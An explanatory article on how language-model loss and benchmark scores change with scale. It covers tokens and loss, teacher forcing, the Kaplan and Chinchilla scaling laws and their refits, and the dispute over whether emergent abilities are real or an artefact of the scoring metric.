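# Scaling next-token language models: the shape of their gains and the limits of their training objective

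## What next-token prediction is, and what could grow with scale

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. It can write by choosing one piece after another. The large models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set most of these numbers by running an enormous body of text through the network and adjusting the parameters to give a higher probability to whatever actually came next. Since the late 2010s, they have used larger networks and more text, and the models have improved. People still disagree about the pattern of that improvement, and about whether predicting the next piece of text can ever produce reliable reasoning and planning.

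### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is usually a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Fragments are a compromise between whole words, which would require an impractically large vocabulary and still leave some words out, and single letters, which keep the vocabulary tiny but make every text several times longer. A typical tokeniser splits "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. One widely used method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

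The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the chain rule:

P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · … · P(xn | x1, …, x(n−1))

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is an exact identity of probability theory, so it holds for any kind of text, but the factors are hard to estimate. Early language models estimated them by counting. A bigram model, for example, bases the probability of a word on how often it followed the previous word in some collection of texts. Counting soon stops working as the histories get longer, because most ten-word sequences occur nowhere else. A neural network replaces the table of counts with a function of all the preceding tokens, up to some maximum length. Models that generate a sequence this way, with each token conditional on all the earlier ones, are called autoregressive.

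Suppose a model reads the text "the cat sat" with each word as one token. It gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.05 after "the", and "sat" 0.2 after "the cat". The text then has probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the three probabilities. With natural logarithms these are 2.30, 3.00 and 1.61, which sum to 6.91 and average 2.30. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten candidates at every position would have the same loss, since the logarithm of 10 is 2.30. If further training raises the probability of "sat" to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.84. On real text the loss cannot fall to zero, because many words could sensibly follow "the cat" and training cannot reveal which one a particular writer chose.

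### Training on the true text, generating from the model's own

Suppose the same model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 after "the", and "cat" only 0.05. During training, the low probability for "cat" adds to the loss at the second position, but the model still makes its third prediction from "the cat", because that is what the text contains. Researchers call this teacher forcing. During generation there is no true text to supply the next token, so the program draws one from the model's probabilities, very possibly "dog", appends it, and computes the next probabilities from "the dog".

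*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) defines training and generation separately. Let p be a prompt and r1, r2, … the true response. Training looks for parameters that maximise the expected sum of log P(ri | p, r1, …, r(i−1)), where each prediction is conditioned on the true earlier tokens. Generation draws each token from the same kind of distribution, but conditioned on the tokens the model has already produced. Conditioning on the true tokens, known as teacher forcing, uses text efficiently because each token is both a prediction target and an input to all later predictions. It also means that the training text never contains the model's own mistakes.

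The distinction matters because either mode can fail. In generation, small errors might accumulate over a long output even if the model predicts very well when given true text. Or training might fail to produce a good predictor, so that the model does badly on new problems of the kind it trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small path-finding task that demonstrates this second failure. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair many generation errors, but it can't help if the model never learned to solve the problem.

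### How developers build a current model

The procedure described so far is pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports that it pretrained its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. For the earlier DeepSeek-V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) reports using 32 to 33 trillion tokens and adding a second objective, multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict later tokens as well as the next one.

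Next comes supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on existing text, now selected examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own attempts at a task, a check scores them, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than writing a good one for the model to copy. Each of DeepSeek's tasks consists of a problem, an environment to work in and a verification system. DeepSeek finishes with distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of more than 40 specialised teacher models. DeepSeek's report stresses that this recipe is conventional. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) treats pretraining, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and RL as the standard sequence, and reproduces it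 on a small scale in chess with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

The finished model also uses computation when people run it. Before its answer, it generates intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with an effort setting between 1 and 100 in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the penalty on each reasoning token shrinks exponentially as the setting rises. Customers who pay for the "max" tier get a setting of 100 and those on "low" get 50, but both tiers use the same parameters.

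The phrase "next-token predictor" is therefore ambiguous, because it can describe either how a model writes or what its training rewards. V4.1-Flash always writes one token after another, so the first sense fits it at every stage of training. The second sense fits pretraining and fine-tuning but not RL, where no existing text supplies a correct next token. Someone who claims that next-token prediction cannot plan might mean either sense, and evidence against the training objective is not automatically evidence against writing one token at a time.

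### Curve shapes, and why both axes need names

Arguments about progress use four shapes. A power law, y = a·x^(−b), changes y by the same factor every time x grows tenfold. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and the next 11 percent reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. An exponential, y = a·2^(t/d), changes y by the same factor every time t grows by a fixed amount. In this formula y doubles whenever t rises by d, and a minus sign in the exponent makes it halve instead. An S-curve starts flat, climbs and levels off under a ceiling. Its usual formula is the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x−m))), where m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. A step has one value below a threshold and another above it.

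These shapes can be hard to tell apart. Far below its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential, so early data fit both about equally well. As k grows, the logistic curve approaches a step. A bigger problem is that the same set of models can produce all four shapes.

In a hypothetical series of six models, each model after the first is trained with ten times the compute of the one before and has half its loss on the tokens of a correct answer. If every token of the answer has the same loss L, the model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L). If the answer is five tokens long and all five must be right, the chance of passing is that probability to the fifth power. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use this calculation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and concede that its assumption of independent errors is not strictly true.

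| Training compute (smallest = 1) | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Better than even odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% | 0.005% | no |
| 10 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | no |
| 100 | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | no |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | no |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | yes |
| 100,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | yes |

The loss follows a power law in compute. The score for five correct tokens, plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, is an S-curve that stays near zero for the first two models. The last column is a step. If developers released one of these models every two years, the loss would halve every two years, which is an exponential decline over time. All of these descriptions apply to the same models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the step case in general form: if a continuous score Z changes gradually with scale and a benchmark records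 only whether Z exceeds some threshold τ, the recorded result can change sharply even though Z does not.

The horizontal axis needs as much care. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plot scores against training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and find similar curves when they use parameter count instead. The curves are similar because most of the model families they examined scaled compute and parameters roughly in proportion. Not all models do. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about as much training compute as its predecessor Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters, so the two models are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even the parameter count depends on which parameters are included. Its main network has 552 billion, but it activates only 8 billion of them for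 each prompt token it processes and 16 billion for each token it generates.

Scale plots also tend to have logarithmic horizontal axes, on which a score that rises in proportion to compute looks like an exponential curve. Calendar time is the least controlled choice of horizontal axis, because compute, data, training methods and the amount of reasoning models do when used all change from one year's models to the next. A trend over time may be real and still leave open which of these changes produced it.

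### The two disputes

Two questions about language models are in dispute. The first is whether their abilities grow smoothly, in sudden steps or exponentially as developers add parameters, data and compute. The second is whether training on next-token prediction limits how well a model can reason and plan, however large it becomes.

Wei and colleagues argue that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores stay near chance up to some scale and then jump well above it, so they infer that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the curve of the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the jumps come from the metric, because the outputs improve steadily and an all-or-nothing score hides the improvement until late. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the ability. A model can become steadily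 more likely to get each digit of a sum right, but a person who needs a five-digit sum has little use for four correct digits. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth some of the jumps but that other discontinuities persist.

The best-known critic of next-token prediction is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. He regards the approach as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Columbia Engineering reports that he called training on the next word "kind of a hack". At Brown University in April 2026, he complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In a debate that The Decoder covered, he said that listing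 probabilities works for a finite vocabulary but breaks down for video, where the possible futures are endless. His case combines criticisms of the training objective, of text as a source of knowledge and of the lack of an explicit model of the world, so an experiment on the objective alone can confirm or refute only part of it.

The opposing view is that the objective suffices given enough computation. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if the training text spells out the intermediate steps. Adam Brown, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated LeCun, argued by analogy that evolution also follows a simple rule and produced great complexity through scale. He also sees no sign that the gains from scaling are running out. Bachmann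 and Nagarajan accept that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution over texts, but they doubt that teacher forcing always finds the right one.

Knowing the shape of the gains would not settle the question of limits, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted correctly only if the model has worked out something further ahead, and the loss on those tokens stays at 3 forever. Those tokens would add only 0.003 to the average, so the curve could keep falling smoothly for years while the failure stayed too small to see.

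## Training series: how loss falls with parameters, data and compute

The evidence for smooth gains comes from series of models that differ only in scale. Researchers fix the network design and the source of text, train dozens or hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of that text, and record each model's final loss. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict the loss of models too expensive to train as experiments. "Law" is a strong word for such a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) conceded that they had no solid theory behind their formulas, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust them.

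The formulas use the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so C is roughly 6ND. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

Keeping everything but scale constant is hard, because each size of model needs its own training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale. A rough one appeared with 64, and it predicted accurately only with 256. A scaling law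 therefore describes the best model that thorough tuning can find at each scale, and a badly tuned model can lie well above the curve. The small models, on which the extrapolation depends, are also the hardest to tune. Among 4-million-parameter models, 7.9 percent of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, against 28.1 percent at 134 million.

### Two laws and a refit

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers reached a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

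With an exponent of 0.050, loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Each halving of the loss takes about a million times more compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line, which is one reason some readers see steady progress in it while others see severely diminishing returns.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during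 training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every model. Partway through a long schedule, a model has a higher loss than it would if the schedule had ended after the same amount of data, so the team underestimated how useful small amounts of data were.

Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a network of finite size, where A scales the penalty and α sets how fast it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Researchers often call the sum of the last two terms the reducible loss.

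The constants that DeepMind published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their best fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them. Rounding added to the error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The published constants implied that a model should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

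The refitted constants can be used to predict a model's loss. For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, so the size penalty is 482.01/(7×10^10)^0.3478 = 0.0815 and the data penalty is 2085.43/(1.4×10^12)^0.3658 = 0.0752. The table adds Gopher, which used about as much training compute as Chinchilla, and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally between size and data.

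| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |

The four decimals are included only so that readers can follow the sums. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, but E is the same in every row, so it cancels when rows are compared. Gopher's data penalty is more than twice its size penalty, which means the model was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of text. That result is good evidence about how to divide compute between model size and data, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the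 curve, because both models used the same amount of compute.

### The floor, and what a small fall buys

Nobody has measured E, the loss floor, directly. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends as models grow, and the inference is uncertain. DeepMind's original fit put E at 1.69, and the refit put it at 1.82. These estimates differ by 0.12, while the refit puts Chinchilla's entire remaining reducible loss at 0.16. E also depends on the text and the tokeniser, so it is not a fixed property of English.

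There is much stronger evidence that some floor exists. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared how well several formulas extrapolated language models' loss to larger training sets. The models had 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters. A power law without a floor had an error of 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a floor brought the error below 0.2 percent for every model.

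The million-fold figure for halving the loss comes from a formula with no floor, which can hold only while the loss is far above the floor. When the floor is included and developers divide compute optimally, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α+β), which is 0.178 for the refitted constants. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 49 times the compute. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, since half of 1.97 is well below the floor of 1.82. Kaplan's team knew the formula had this limit and wrote that their trends must eventually level off. They also suggested that the distance to the floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, because even a small cut in that distance might mean a large improvement in quality.

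A small fall in loss can matter, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, or about 1.3 percent. But the loss is an average per token, so the difference adds up over a text. Chinchilla would give a typical thousand-token passage about 150 billion times the probability that Gopher would. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Some of that gain may not come from the better split between size and data, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser and the mix of training text.

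A fall in average loss can also be small because it is concentrated in a few tokens. Learning to predict the one token in a thousand that has to be worked out in advance would lower the average loss by only 0.003. According to the refitted law, a model of Chinchilla's size would get the same fall from about 11 percent more compute, so a new skill and a slightly longer training run can look identical on the loss curve.

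### Where a single power law fails

Even the first series had a kink in it. Kaplan and colleagues found a conspicuous lump in their compute curve where the best model changed from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer networks out of their fit. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves with such bends, a "broken" power law. With a single break it reads:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1·f)

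Here x is the scale, y is the loss or an error rate, and a is the floor. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c0. When x is far above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−c1), and the exponent becomes c0 + c1. The constant f sets how abruptly the exponent changes. Each additional break adds another bracket. With enough brackets the formula can match any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it, and Caballero's team rightly judged it by how well it extrapolates.

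Adding breaks to the power law barely improves the fit to language-model loss, since a single power law with a floor already errs by less than 0.2 percent. Breaks help more with error rates on particular tasks. On a set of BIG-Bench tasks, the single power law with a floor erred by 0.4 to 3.2 percent and the broken one by 0.3 to 1.1 percent. The hardest case was a small network learning to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The broken power law described this bend very well, but it predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when Caballero's team included runs with at least 720 examples, which were already past the bend.

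More recent work has found that the loss itself can depart from a single power-law term. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper on optimisers, fits its loss curves with a floor plus two power-law terms in compute. The term that shrinks more slowly eventually outweighs the other, so the curve flattens, and extrapolating from its steep early part would predict too low a loss.

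Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object to the plus sign between the two penalties. If the penalties simply add, a given increase in data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Their measurements showed that it helps the large one more. They therefore raise the sum to a power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 gives DeepMind's formula, which is accurate in the middle of the range but errs by several percent where model size and data are most out of balance. On three of the team's own runs, at about 10^22 FLOP and larger than any used in the fit, adding k reduced the average error from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On a second set of large runs, from an earlier project, the error fell only from 2.5 percent to 2.3 percent.

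On a loss near 2, an error of 5 percent is 0.1, about twice the reduction Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute. The choice of formula also affects how developers should divide compute between parameters and data. Videau and colleagues calculate that, when extended to the scale of frontier models, the two versions give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of a hundred.

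### When the text runs out

According to the formula, enlarging a model without adding training text can reduce the loss only so far. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.075 however large the model becomes, so the loss can never fall below 1.89, which is higher than the minimum with unlimited text.

Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but past some point it starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and its loss on new text stops falling or even rises. Kaplan and colleagues measured this by training models on fixed subsets of their text and stopping when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. They found that a model with eight times as many parameters needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. Repetition did little harm in their standard run, which processed about 131 billion tokens in roughly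 six passes over a collection of 22 billion, and only the largest models showed any sign of overfitting. When they cut the collection to about 20 million tokens, overfitting set in very early and their formula no longer fitted the results.

DeepMind's runs all used less than one full pass through the data, so D in the formula counts only fresh tokens. A developer who goes through a trillion tokens four times and enters four trillion for D assumes that a repeated token lowers loss as much as a new one, which none of those runs tested. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model would need 21 trillion fresh tokens at one trillion parameters and 216 trillion at ten trillion. DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens for V4.1-Flash, which is between those estimates.

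### How far the curve has been followed

Kaplan's compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and the team saw no deviation at the upper end, but it conflicted with their data law at larger scales. Their recipe added data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what the data could support. They put this point at about 10^4 petaflop-days (close to 10^24 FLOP) and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down there or earlier. Chinchilla, trained with 5.76×10^23 FLOP and 1.4 trillion tokens, is already in that region. Growing the data in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann's team recommended, removes most of the conflict. Tokens then grow as the square root of compute, and Kaplan's data law gives a loss that falls with compute with an exponent of 0.048, close to the compute law's 0.050.

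The later series include less evidence at large scale than their influence suggests. DeepMind's fitted models stop at 16 billion parameters, and DeepMind noted that it had only two comparable runs at large scale. It also saw some curvature at high compute in the relation between budget and best model size. Videau's largest test runs had 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens. V4.1-Flash trained on about a hundred times as many tokens and activates only a fraction of its parameters at a time, so constants fitted to fully active networks do not apply to it. None of these series can show whether a current frontier model departs from the fitted curve. Checking this would require the model's final loss, its parameter and token counts, and a set of smaller models that the developer trained on the same text with the same recipe.

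Extrapolation is imprecise even within a well-measured series. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted DeepMind's formula in the usual way to four published series, including that of Meta's Llama 3, then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the usual fitting method often fails to find the best constants. But on artificial data, where they could prove that two fits were both within 1 percent of the best possible fitting error, the two estimates still differed 75-fold.

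Loss can still be predicted accurately, because the curve is so flat. Under the refitted law, giving a model at Chinchilla's scale 14 times the compute lowers its loss by only about 3 percent, and giving it 146 times the compute lowers it by less than 5 percent. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about the loss and far off about the compute needed to reach it. It is fairly safe to predict that loss will keep falling smoothly over another tenfold increase in compute, but not to predict how much compute a loss of 1.9 will take, unless that target is close to what existing models achieve.

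### An average over tokens

All these laws predict an average loss, which can be the same for quite different models. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads text step by step. The LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction requires using a longer stretch of text. The average alone would show that the LSTMs were worse, but not that the gap came from later tokens.

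Chinchilla also improved on average but not on every task. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also did worse on four of 62 BIG-Bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Eight reversals in 119 comparisons could be partly chance, but several involve mathematics or logic, which fits poorly with the view that lower loss means better reasoning. The scaling law makes no prediction about individual subjects, because none of its terms refers to them.

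Kaplan's team recognized this limitation from the start. They compared the loss curve to economic growth, which can look smooth in total without showing which inventions produced it. Loss can fall smoothly even if models learn individual skills abruptly, as long as they learn many skills at different scales and each lowers the loss a little. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39 percent of benchmark tasks improve predictably with scale. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. If that holds up, the loss determines what such a model can do, but researchers still have to test a model at that loss to find out what its abilities are.

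## Benchmark scores: reported jumps, the metric explanation and tests of forecasting

Developers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In 2022, scores on many benchmarks showed the sudden jumps known as emergent abilities, although the loss fell smoothly.

### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues collected these cases from published results. Most came from few-shot prompting, in which a model reads a few solved examples and then a new question, without further training. One large source was BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, with scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 and for Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The table lists some of the best-known jumps. Its last column gives the training compute of the first model above chance, divided by that of the next smaller model in the same family.

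| Test | Model family | Last size near chance | First size above chance | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, three digits | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic (BIG-Bench) | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
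| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 |

Guessing earns 25 percent on MMLU, 50 percent on Word in Context (a test of word meanings) and almost nothing in arithmetic.

Some of these jumps are weak evidence that the gains were sudden. The data include no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the published plot would look the same if MMLU scores had climbed steadily across that 43-fold range of compute. GPT-3's arithmetic score is stronger evidence, because it rose above its floor with less than a doubling of compute.

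Two members of Wei's team also sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 tasks that showed a jump, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Nearly as many, 58, improved smoothly. Another 45 stayed at chance for every model, including sudoku, program synthesis and finding checkmate in one move. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because they had too few questions or their scores were unrelated to model size. No type of task was clearly prone to jumping. Arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples, but arithmetic and mathematics tasks jumped relatively rarely, while tasks on analogies and word senses were among those that jumped most often. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting depended on a judgement about what counts as "near chance".

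The size at which scores on a given task jump also varies between model families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although it was trained with less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data, with more code and more languages, may explain this, but nobody has tested the explanation by retraining the models and changing one factor at a time.

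The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context. Its developers suggested that the network design or the autoregressive objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of network and the same objective, using about eight times as much compute. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence of a limit on next-token prediction.

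### How an all-or-nothing score makes a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues accept the plots but attribute the jumps to the scoring rule. They use "emergence" to mean a sharp and unpredictable rise.

The earlier example of six hypothetical models used five-token answers. For an answer of L tokens, the chance of passing under exact match, which requires every token to be right, is p^L, where p = e^(−loss) is the accuracy per token. An alternative score is the token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which is linear in p. For a ten-token answer, the two scores compare as follows.

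| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of errors falls from five to two, but exact match rises by only 11 points. When accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average falls by less than one error, but exact match rises by 56 points. Exact match alone therefore makes the first improvement look much smaller than the second, even though the first removes more errors.

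The rise in exact-match accuracy comes at a larger scale for longer answers, even if the model predicts every token equally well. For an answer of L tokens, accuracy reaches 50 percent when the loss per token falls to ln 2 divided by L, which is 0.14 for five tokens and 0.07 for ten.

Small tests flatten the early part of the curve further. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 91 percent of the time. A far worse model would usually score zero too, so their scores would not show the difference between them.

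Most multiple-choice tests don't require a long answer, so Schaeffer and colleagues need a different explanation for jumps in those scores. The usual scoring rule gives a model a point if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. With two options, a model that goes from 0.45 to 0.49 on the right one still gets no point, while a model that reaches 0.51 gets a full point. That explains a jump on one question. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if a large share of them cross that threshold at about the same scale, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

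### Re-scoring the same answers

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had the four GPT-3 models then available to outsiders, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, the models showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by edit distance. The team then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

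This is the best evidence for the metric explanation, because the answers stay the same and only the scoring changes. However, smoothness is hard to judge from four models, especially when the two largest differ 26-fold in size.

Most of the other models were closed to outsiders, so the team used the published BIG-Bench results. It calculated an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). If five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50 percent, the total change is 50 points and the typical step is 1 point, so the emergence score is 50. If they score 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 percent, the emergence score is 4.

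Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps by this measure. The hand-sorted list also had jumps under few metrics. There were four, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps. If most tasks use one of those two metrics, most jumps would fall under them whatever the cause, so the 92 percent should be compared with the share of smoothly improving tasks that use them.

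Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that there are many places to look for a jump, so a few would appear by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations, although they put the number at about a million. Chance could explain isolated jumps, but it is unlikely to explain the results on MMLU, where GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all rose above the level of random guessing.

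For LaMDA, the team could change the metric itself. When it used the Brier score to re-score tasks that had shown a jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

The team then produced jumps on purpose, in image models that had shown none. The average squared error of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs falls smoothly as the networks grow. When the team instead counted the images with an error below a cutoff, the score for some cutoffs stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Networks that recognise handwritten digits and characters showed the same pattern when they got credit for a group of images only if they classified every image in it correctly. These experiments show that a metric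 alone can create a jump, but not that it did so on any particular language benchmark.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. His paper is more careful, allowing that language models may have real emergent abilities and that human judgements of quality may have their own thresholds.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

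Wei replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want the exact answer. Anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any amount of partial credit would be arbitrary. This reply does not affect Schaeffer's calculation, but it weakens the case for the word "mirage", because the person who needs the sum sees a real change.

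In the original survey, Wei and colleagues had already re-scored six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA jumped, using the loss on the correct answer. On all six, the loss was improving while the usual score was still flat, as the metric explanation requires. But on some tasks the loss curve also bent at the point where the score rose sharply. Wei points to a large kink in the loss on a task that asks for transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. Exact match cannot explain that kink, because loss involves no all-or-nothing rule.

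The survey's second check was weaker. Wei and colleagues applied metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, to three tasks that require written answers, and the jumps remained. In simulations, however, Schaeffer and colleagues found that small changes in the error rate can sharply change both scores. BLEU combines the match rates for runs of one to four tokens, and a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A three-token answer identical to the reference therefore scores zero, because it contains no run of four. A jump that remains after a change from exact match to BLEU may still be an effect of scoring.

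Wei's better examples are tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then climbs steeply. Asking for a chain of thought likewise made small models do worse than answering directly, and helped only models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. In Schaeffer's calculation, exact match always rises when per-token accuracy rises, so steady improvement in per-token accuracy cannot produce a dip, and something in the answers must have got worse first.

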